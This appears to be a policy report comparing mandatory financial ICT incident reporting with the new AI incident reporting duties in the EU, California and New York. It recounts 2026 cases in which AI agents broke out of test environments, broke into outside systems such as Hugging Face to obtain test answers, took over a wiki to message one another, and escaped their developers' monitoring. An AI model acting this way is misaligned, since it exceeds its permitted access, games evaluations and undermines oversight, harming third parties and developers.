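# What mandatory financial ICT incident reporting teaches about AI incident reporting

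## How incident reporting works and which rules are compared

Incident reporting means telling an outside body what went wrong, how bad it was and, later, why it happened. It is routine in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Financial firms do it mainly for failures of information and communication technology (ICT), meaning the computer systems, networks and data they run on. Examples include a payment system that stops, a supplier's faulty update that takes down a banking app, and an intruder who copies customer records. EU and US law requires banks to report the worst of these failures to a supervisor, the public authority that oversees them (the "competent authority" in EU law).

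Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have reporting duties too, under laws in the EU, California and New York. Those laws are new, but European payment firms have filed incident reports since 2018, so finance is an obvious place to look for lessons. The lessons may not transfer, because much of what a bank reports, such as hours of downtime and numbers of blocked payments, has no clear counterpart when an AI model misbehaves.

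This report uses three sets of rules to show how financial incident reporting works. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers nearly the whole European financial sector. NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, covers essential and important sectors of the wider economy. Three US banking agencies issued the third in 2021, and it is usually called the 36-hour rule after its deadline.

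### What a report is for

The most obvious purpose of incident reporting is early warning, because an incident at one bank may be the first sign of an attack on many. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the US rule. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) explains that prompt notice lets these agencies see a threat while it is still emerging and react before it becomes systemic.

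Reporting an incident can also help a bank get assistance. A US bank in difficulty can ask for help through an office of the Treasury, which coordinates technical support from government agencies, on site or remotely, and helps identify who else is at risk. The regulators wanted early notice partly so that they could approve such requests quickly. They also meant to learn from incidents by comparing them across banks and adjusting their guidance and supervision.

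Learning from an incident requires different information from warning others about it, and at a different time. A bank that reports to its supervisor within hours of an outage seldom knows the cause, and by the time it does, a warning is too late to be useful. The EU therefore uses staged reporting: a short first notice, then fuller reports as the facts become known. The European Parliament and Council's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) justifies the stages as a balance between swift reports, which limit the spread of an incident and let a firm seek assistance, and in-depth reports, from which whole sectors can draw lessons. It adds that reporting should not pull staff away from handling the incident.

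Incident reporting can also serve to hold firms accountable, but this purpose is hard to combine with the others. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) distinguish systems meant for safety learning from those meant to hold firms responsible through corrective action or penalties. They find that few systems do both, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. For example, people won't voluntarily report incidents to a regulator if they expect a fine. Accountability can still reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under US state laws requiring firms to report data breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practice.

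The financial rules pursue both goals. A European bank reports incidents to the same authority that can investigate and penalise it, according to *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, EUR-Lex's official summary of DORA. Wei and Heim's warning applies less strongly here because a bank that fails to report a reportable incident breaks the law. It still matters in doubtful cases, where someone at the bank must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, knowing that this authority will read the report.

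### One report, from detection to follow-up

Suppose the customers of a European bank find one morning that they cannot make transfers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022), the adopted text of DORA, sets out what the bank must do next and what it should already have done. The bank must have early-warning indicators, procedures for tracking incidents and people with assigned roles. It must also log every ICT incident, including the many it will never report.

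Next the bank classifies the outage. DORA lists six criteria:

- the clients, counterparties and transactions affected, together with any damage to reputation
- how long the incident lasts, including service downtime
- its geographical spread
- losses of data
- how critical the affected services are
- the economic cost

Secondary legislation turns these into thresholds. An incident that meets them is a *major incident*, DORA's term for one severe enough that the firm must report it. The bank classifies its own incidents, so the supervisor normally hears only about those the bank considers major, and the rest stay in the bank's log.

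If the outage is major, the bank sends its supervisor an initial notification on a standard template, or by other means if the outage prevents it from submitting the template. The notification must include enough information for the supervisor to judge how significant the incident is and whether it affects other countries. The bank must also inform its senior management and board. If the incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must tell those clients without undue delay about the incident and what it has done to limit the harm.

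An intermediate report follows once the situation has changed significantly, and the supervisor can ask for further updates. DORA requires the final report once the bank has finished its root-cause analysis and can replace its estimates with actual figures, whether or not the fix is in place. A bank may outsource all of this reporting but remains legally responsible for it.

The supervisor must acknowledge each report, starting with the first notice, and pass the details to other authorities. It sends them to national cybersecurity bodies and to the European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies responsible for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. The European Central Bank (ECB) also receives them when the firm is a bank, a payment institution or an electronic money institution. The authorities that wind up failing banks receive them if the incident threatens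 functions those authorities would need to keep running. The EU-level bodies then assess whether supervisors in other countries should know and, if so, alert them.

The reporting bank's supervisor may, where feasible, offer feedback or high-level guidance, such as anonymised intelligence about similar threats, and may discuss remedies, but it is not required to do either. Finally, the European Supervisory Authorities publish anonymised yearly statistics on incidents across the sector, including their impact, their costs and what firms did about them.

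### DORA and the payment rules before it

DORA applies to twenty categories of firm, including banks, insurers, stock exchanges, investment firms, fund managers, pension funds, credit rating agencies, crypto-asset service providers and crowdfunding platforms. The law exempts some small entities, such as insurance intermediaries below a certain size and pension schemes with no more than 15 members. It also covers third-party providers, the outside companies whose technology financial firms depend on, but it does not count them as financial entities or require them to report incidents.

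Much of this was new in 2025, but banks and payment firms had been reporting major payment incidents since 2018 under PSD2, the EU's revised Payment Services Directive. They had to tell the authority in their home country about major operational and security incidents that harmed payment services or were likely to. The reporting process needed trimming within three years, and the European Banking Authority's *EBA publishes final revised Guidelines on major incident reporting under PSD2* (2021) announced simpler templates and a narrower focus on incidents with significant impact.

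DORA was meant mostly to fix overlapping and inconsistent reporting rules. Reporting thresholds and incident categories varied between countries. A firm with banking, investment and payment licences from different authorities could owe reports under each. An older cybersecurity directive added reporting requirements for banks and exchanges that their governments had designated as essential. The largest banks also had to report through another channel. In a question recorded in the European Banking Authority's *Duplicate ICT Incident Reporting*, the industry association AFME described a separate ECB portal for significant cyber incidents and asked whether banks had to keep using it alongside DORA.

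DORA's reporting rules began to apply on 17 January 2025. On the same day, the European Banking Authority withdrew its PSD2 incident reporting guidelines in *The EBA repeals the Guidelines on major incident reporting* (2025). PSD2 reporting still applies to a few payment firms that fall outside DORA. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA repeals the guidelines on major incident reporting under the PSD2* (2025), the authority thought these firms too few, and their market share too small, to justify keeping guidelines for them. DORA also requires banks and payment firms to report major payment incidents that involve no ICT failure, because PSD2 had required it and lawmakers did not want to lose those reports.

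### NIS2 and the US 36-hour rule

NIS2 is a general cybersecurity law rather than a financial one. It sets common minimum requirements for sectors such as energy, transport, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure, on the reasoning that a disruption in one sector can spread to others. It generally covers medium-sized and large organisations in the listed sectors, plus some smaller ones whose role is critical. It classes them as "essential" or "important" entities, which are supervised differently. Both report what NIS2 calls *significant incidents* to a national computer security incident response team or to the competent authority. Because NIS2 is a directive, it works through national laws, which member states had to adopt by October 2024. Osborne Clarke's *NIS 2 Directive* (2025) marks up the text with amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

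Banking is one of the sectors NIS2 covers, but banks do not have to report the same incident under both NIS2 and DORA. By its own terms, DORA is *lex specialis*, the more specific law that prevails over the general one. NIS2 likewise provides that, for financial firms within DORA's scope, DORA's provisions on ICT risk, incident reporting and supervision apply instead of its own. A bank therefore files under DORA, and its supervisor forwards the details to the NIS2 authorities. NIS2 still matters to the comparison with AI because it shows what the same legislature, in the same year, thought suitable for firms outside finance, many of which had no supervisor of the kind banks have had for generations.

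The US 36-hour rule is narrower and simpler. It covers banking organisations, which include national and state banks, savings associations, bank holding companies and the US operations of foreign banks. Each notifies its primary federal regulator, the one of the three agencies that supervises it. The rule took effect on 1 April 2022, and banks had to comply from 1 May. A bank must report any *notification incident*, roughly a computer-security incident that has seriously disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to. Companies that provide services to banks have a separate duty to warn their bank customers. The rule requires one early notice but no set series of later reports, so it is much more useful for warning and response than for learning.

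In the US, too, banks already filed reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and had guidance on responding to unauthorised access to customer information. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC judged that through these channels they did not learn of some incidents they needed to know about, and often learned of the others too late. Most of the 35 comments on their proposed reporting rule were supportive. Four commenters opposed it, arguing that it would be burdensome, duplicate existing duties or interfere with incident response.

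### Eighteen thousand firms and a handful

How many firms report under DORA? The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) does not give the number outright, but it can be worked out. The report counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025 and puts the average at 0.18 per firm, so

$$\frac{3{,}383}{0.18} \approx 18{,}800 \text{ firms.}$$

Because the 0.18 is rounded, the true rate could lie between 0.175 and 0.185, which would put the population between about 18,300 and 19,300. The count leaves out roughly 15% of notified incidents, whose final reports had not arrived in time, but this doesn't affect the result because the published average is based on the same 3,383 incidents. As a rough check, DORA's preamble puts the number of financial entities in the EU at approximately 22,000. That figure predates the final list of exemptions, which may explain some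 of the gap.

There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, though the exact number is less certain than the number of financial firms and depends on where one draws the line. At the 2025 rate, an average financial firm would report a major incident once every five or six years. No single firm learns much from that, but supervisors receive thousands of reports a year from across the sector and can see which causes recur. Ten AI developers reporting at the same rate would produce about two reports a year, or about six at the higher rate for banks alone (0.57 per firm). Nobody knows what the real rate for AI would be, and it could easily be far higher. Still, a regulator with a few dozen reports from a few companies can study individual cases but cannot use them to tune a threshold the way a financial regulator can.

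Having few AI developers also helps, because a regulator could know each one individually and have its staff read every report in full, which no authority could do for 18,800 firms. But it makes reports harder to anonymize. Removing a bank's name from its report does a good deal to hide which bank it is, but with only a handful of AI companies, the description of the model or event could identify the company even without its name.

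### Wei and Heim's seven dimensions

Regimes this different can be compared by the choices that any reporting system has to make. Wei and Heim, researchers at RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe these choices with seven dimensions of institutional design. They derived the dimensions from the literature on AI governance and on nine industries with well-established incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then sorted existing reporting systems by these dimensions. The last column below applies the scheme to DORA, which is not among their cases.

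| Dimension | Options in the framework | Where DORA falls |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Both |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Financial firms report to their supervisors |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Closest to security, but includes ordinary breakdowns |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazards; situations; near misses; harm events | Mostly harm events; firms may also notify significant cyber threats |
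| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandatory for major incidents, voluntary for threats |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous | Authorities know the firm; published statistics do not name it |
| Action after the report | Information sharing; disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Forwarding, possible feedback, yearly statistics, supervisory measures |

In the fourth row, a *hazard* is a condition in the system itself, such as a flaw in a model. A *situation* arises once that hazard meets conditions outside the system. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a *harm event* is one that caused harm. Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents.

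The framework has three limits that matter here. All nine case studies are American, and Wei and Heim caution that some lessons may not apply in other countries. They did not weigh costs against benefits, so they leave open whether incident reporting is the best tool for AI. Most importantly, they exclude security incidents because these may need different processes. DORA, NIS2 and the US rule largely concern the security and continuity of computer systems. The financial evidence therefore fills a gap in their study, but it comes from the kind of incident they considered least like those their framework covers.

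### Four conditions for carrying a feature over

Classifying a feature does not show whether it will work in another industry, as one of Wei and Heim's cases illustrates. NASA, rather than the regulator, runs a confidential reporting system for US aviation that has collected more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of some 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective.

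Four conditions, which are not part of Wei and Heim's framework, make a reasonable test of whether a feature of financial reporting would carry over to frontier AI. A feature that fails any one of them would need redesigning first. (Passing all four is no guarantee of success. A feature might pass and still cost more than it is worth.)

1. **What the feature measures exists in AI.** DORA's downtime criterion presupposes a service that is either running or not. A model that deceives the people testing it may be running perfectly well, and then there is no downtime to count.

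2. **The reporter can observe it.** A bank can see its own payments fail, and if its monitoring misses the failure its customers will soon be on the phone. A developer may see much less of what its model does inside another company's systems. Wei and Heim note that some AI hazards may be discoverable only by outsiders, such as independent experts or the testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

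3. **The reporter has reason to disclose it.** The reason might be a penalty for silence, legal protection, the hope of help, or simply the likelihood that the story will come out anyway. A legal duty on its own can be surprisingly weak. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and Kesari found that companies there did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thief had taken the key as well.

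4. **The recipient can act on it.** A bank supervisor can warn other banks, bring in technical help or require changes, and it has staff who understand how a bank works. Whoever receives an AI report needs comparable expertise and some power to act on what it learns. There also has to be something to do. Wei and Heim point out that a security hole can often be patched, whereas a safety failure in an AI model may be much harder to fix in the model itself, and that the field has yet to agree on how to investigate or even classify such failures.

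## What AI developers must report, and the incidents of 2026

A European bank's ICT reporting duties are set out in one law, while a frontier AI developer's are spread across the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a voluntary EU code that adds details the Act leaves out, and US state laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test environment.

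### The AI Act's two reporting duties

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems and has a reporting duty for each. A general-purpose model is a trained network that can do many different tasks, and a system is a product or service that someone builds on a model.

Article 55, the duty for models, matters most to frontier developers. It binds "providers", the Act's word for companies that develop models and put them on the market, when their models carry systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this risk stems from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model carries it if training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. *Article 55* requires providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office, the part of the European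 Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", which sets no limit in hours or days.

*Serious incident* is the Act's term for an AI incident that must be reported. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), under which an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

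- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four harms must have already happened, so a warning sign without damage does not qualify. DLA Piper adds that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all, which has drawn wide criticism from industry. The definition also fits Article 55 awkwardly because it describes the malfunction of a *system*, while Article 55 puts the duty on the developer of a *model*, who may not control or even see the system that malfunctioned.

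Article 73, which sets the reporting duty for AI systems, covers only those the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of the law that affects people in several EU countries.

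Much of Article 73 would look familiar to a bank. The provider may submit an incomplete first report and follow it with a full one. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. For many high-risk systems, Article 73 requires a provider that already reports under equivalent EU rules to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring software and reports under DORA could plausibly benefit from this.

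The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) followed in September and gives early warning and accountability as goals of reporting, which are also aims of the financial rules. It covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't define what counts as a serious incident for a frontier model.

### Graded deadlines in the Code of Practice

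The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills some of the gaps in Article 55. Developers of general-purpose models can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, or they can decline to sign it and show compliance in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers incidents.

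Commitment 9 of the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory does not need to prove causation. ALLAI (2025), describing the infrastructure case, notes that a reasonable suspicion is enough.

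The five-day deadline matters most for the events of 2026, because cybersecurity breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). The Code thus sets a deadline for reporting breaches that the Act, read literally, may not require anyone to report. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The Code also uses staged reporting. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the sequence as a first report, updates every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and the root cause. Signatories must also follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users, outside parties and companies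 that build on their models a clear way to report incidents.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for Article 55 reports. The template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds:

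- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

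A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Deception of the developer is the only one of the four kinds of reportable incident that requires no actual harm.

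A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and may amend the report as it learns more. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both use essentially California's definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours. As amended, the RAISE Act sends reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department already requires financial firms to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so New York will be the first place where one agency receives incident reports from both financial firms and AI developers.

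| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Infrastructure disruption / cybersecurity breach / death / other serious harm | 2 / 5 / 10 / 15 days | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Applies to signatories |
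| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Little or no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| SB 53 (California) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | In force |
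| RAISE Act (New York) | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postpones the core rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It does not postpone Article 73, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules determine which systems are high-risk, and until they apply, Article 73 covers hardly any systems.

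The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, when, as Tech Policy Press explains, it gained the powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. When OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face in July, it was therefore legally required to report serious incidents, but no regulator could yet punish it for failing to.

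### What the companies disclosed, and to whom

Hugging Face runs a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) left its test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to obtain the answers to the test. Two models powered the agent. According to The Next Web, one was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, and OpenAI said the other, an internal research model it had never released, was chiefly responsible.

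OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly in July, and the Romanian edition of Forbes had covered it by the 22nd (Pană, 2026, *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*). On 5 August two OpenAI employees spent forty minutes reconstructing the incident at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The company also published a technical report and allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. It had also reported the breach to the AI Office by 18 September, when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article about a different incident.

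This is a lot of disclosure for a corporate breach, but OpenAI could disclose only what it had noticed. According to the summary of the conference talk in Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the company's monitoring system missed the models' conduct, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage.

Anthropic disclosed its own case the same summer. During testing, one of its Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Fischer and Presta describe Anthropic's published report on these incidents as comprehensive. It is less clear what Anthropic told the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. This is not necessarily the same as filing a report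 under Article 55.

Independent security researchers were the first to disclose the RubyGems incident. On 11 September they published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report.

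Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a fourth incident. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts and using the wiki to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found this incident too, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report the incident. Both accounts seem to be based on the same Commission warning that incident reports are more than a tick-box exercise, so one outlet has probably misunderstood it.

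Fischer and Presta give two further examples of reporting without a fixed deadline or recipient. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. DORA's initial notification exists so that firms share such findings early. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

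### Whether a break-in counts as a serious incident

OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not settle whether the law required a report. Article 55 requires one only if the event was a serious incident, the Act's research exemption does not cover it, and the duty applies to the model. In a dispute, the Commission would have to win on all three points.

Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face break-in meets the definition. It did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. They add that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, which makes it harder to argue that those attacks infringed fundamental rights. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch and Bastians conclude instead that the break-in was reportable, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

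Two documents besides the Act support the case for reporting. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include such breaches among serious incidents. Neither document is decisive, because the guidelines are not binding and the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so it cannot add a fifth harm to the four that legislators chose. Still, a company that has signed the Code has weak grounds for arguing that a break-in at another company's servers is the wrong kind of event to report.

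One could also argue from the Act's wording that a break-in is a serious incident. Such an incident may lead to harm "directly or indirectly", and a company must pay to investigate, repair and secure servers that an intruder has entered. The Act does not define "serious harm to property", so it is unclear whether these costs qualify. A court could accept that a break-in at Hugging Face, or at the three organisations Claude entered, did such harm, but it would have to stretch the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

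RubyGems and the German wiki are weaker candidates for mandatory reporting. OpenAI says its agents did only ordinary work on RubyGems, a public site. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a flaw, but even if they are right, an attempt is not one of the four harms. The Next Web observes that the agents stole nothing in the wiki incident and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, which leaves a model's unintended behaviour without an obvious reporting deadline. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appears to be the most serious of its known incidents.

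California's definition is no easier to satisfy, and according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met it. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the category most likely to cover the Hugging Face incident is deception of the developer. But according to Küsters's summary of the conference talk, concealment was not the main problem. Some of the models' written reasoning appeared to show that they recognised their actions were illegitimate, and OpenAI failed to pick this out among millions of other records. This favours OpenAI, because a model has hardly deceived its developer if it leaves the evidence in plain view, even if the developer never looks.

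### Whether the research exemption covers testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model or system reaches the market. Because of this exclusion, Küsters concludes that the most consequential AI security incident to date, which occurred while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He sees the gap as structural because developers run their most demanding evaluations before release. Aviation avoids this gap because independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

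The opposing argument starts with Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. It's hard to see what the word "development" would add if the exemption covered everything before release. A defender of the exemption could answer that the word refers to continued development after release. That answer is reasonable, but it would mean that the duty to assess development risks doesn't apply until the riskiest testing is over.

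The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. The Act uses that phrase for tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory to see how a system performs in its intended use. OpenAI planned no such test, even though the break-in affected Hugging Face's real servers. The Commission would have to argue either that the exception depends on where a test ends up, whatever the developer intended, or that breaking into another company is not research or testing at all. The second argument seems better, because the exemption protects research and testing, and a developer can test a model without breaking into another company's servers.

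### Whether an unreleased model is in scope

Even without the research exemption, Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from that definition. If the research model acted alone, this exclusion is the company's strongest argument, because a provider is someone who puts a model on the market, and nobody had done that with this one.

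But it didn't act alone. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when the break-in occurred, at least one of the two models was in scope, and OpenAI was its provider. The Commission could then argue that the duty to report incidents involving Sol covers this one, whatever the other model's status. Sol's status at the time of the break-in is what counts, even though OpenAI seems to have discovered its agents' conduct about two months late.

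The Commission has another way to bring an unreleased model into scope. According to answers published by the European Commission (2024), a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use can be exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. A developer that uses an unreleased frontier model inside the company might therefore have put it on the market in the legal sense without selling it to anyone. However, "putting into service" means first use in the EU for the system's intended purpose, and it is doubtful that a test qualifies, especially one run in California.

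The dispute could be resolved differently for each incident. In the Hugging Face case, the research model's status matters only if Sol's involvement doesn't already bring the incident under Article 55. For RubyGems and the wiki, The Next Web notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the argument about unreleased models extends to the agents on the wiki. If those agents ran on released models doing ordinary work, the exemption and the market question would not apply, and OpenAI's only defence would be the lack of demonstrable harm.

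Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism, how developers should report serious incidents that arise before release. Otherwise, he warns, the public may learn of the next case only if a company again chooses to present it at a conference.

### The Commission's questions and the investigations that may follow

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break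 out of, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their own incidents, after the AI Office had found their voluntary documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation of both companies, and Fischer and Presta also say that the AI Office opened one. But in December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

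The Commission now looks likely to open formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to investigate both companies and could open the cases that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. Citing the same report, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected any EU-based organisations. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

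Bloomberg's sources also indicated that the Commission might argue that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This corresponds to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b), rather than the reporting duty in 55(1)(c). The Commission could then find against OpenAI or Anthropic without deciding whether a break-in is a serious incident. It would still have to overcome the research exemption, and several lawyers said in October that it could not, because both incidents happened during testing.

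## Severity thresholds: which incidents must be reported

Much of the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in concerns which incidents the AI Act requires a developer to report. Financial regulators have set reporting thresholds in two ways. They can set numbers, such as hours of downtime or the share of customers affected, and have the firm check each incident against them. Or they can describe in words how severe an incident must be and let the firm judge whether it qualifies. DORA relies mainly on numbers, the US 36-hour rule relies on judgement, and NIS2 uses both.

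### DORA's limits and how they combine

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* sets thresholds for DORA's criteria. An incident meets a threshold if any one of the conditions beside it holds.

| Criterion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the counterparties involved in the service; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterparty that matters especially to the firm's business or to the market |
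| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or a likely loss of clients that would materially hurt the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours in all, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical or important function |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data losses | Harm to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that sets back the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
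| Economic cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

A firm that can't count the affected clients or transactions must estimate them from a comparable period. The costs it counts include overtime, lost revenue, compensation and legal advice, but not routine maintenance or later improvements, and it may not deduct money it recovers. The threshold of 100,000 clients matters only for services with more than a million clients, because 10% is the lower figure for smaller ones. The Commission added it because an outage at a very large bank can affect many people and still fall short of 10% of clients.

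One threshold is usually not enough. The incident must first have affected a critical service, which is an easier test than it sounds: any financial service that requires authorisation qualifies, and so does any successful malicious intrusion. The incident must then either meet two of the thresholds in the table or be a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses, which is sufficient without a second threshold. In symbols,

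$$\text{major} \iff C \land (I \lor n \ge 2)$$

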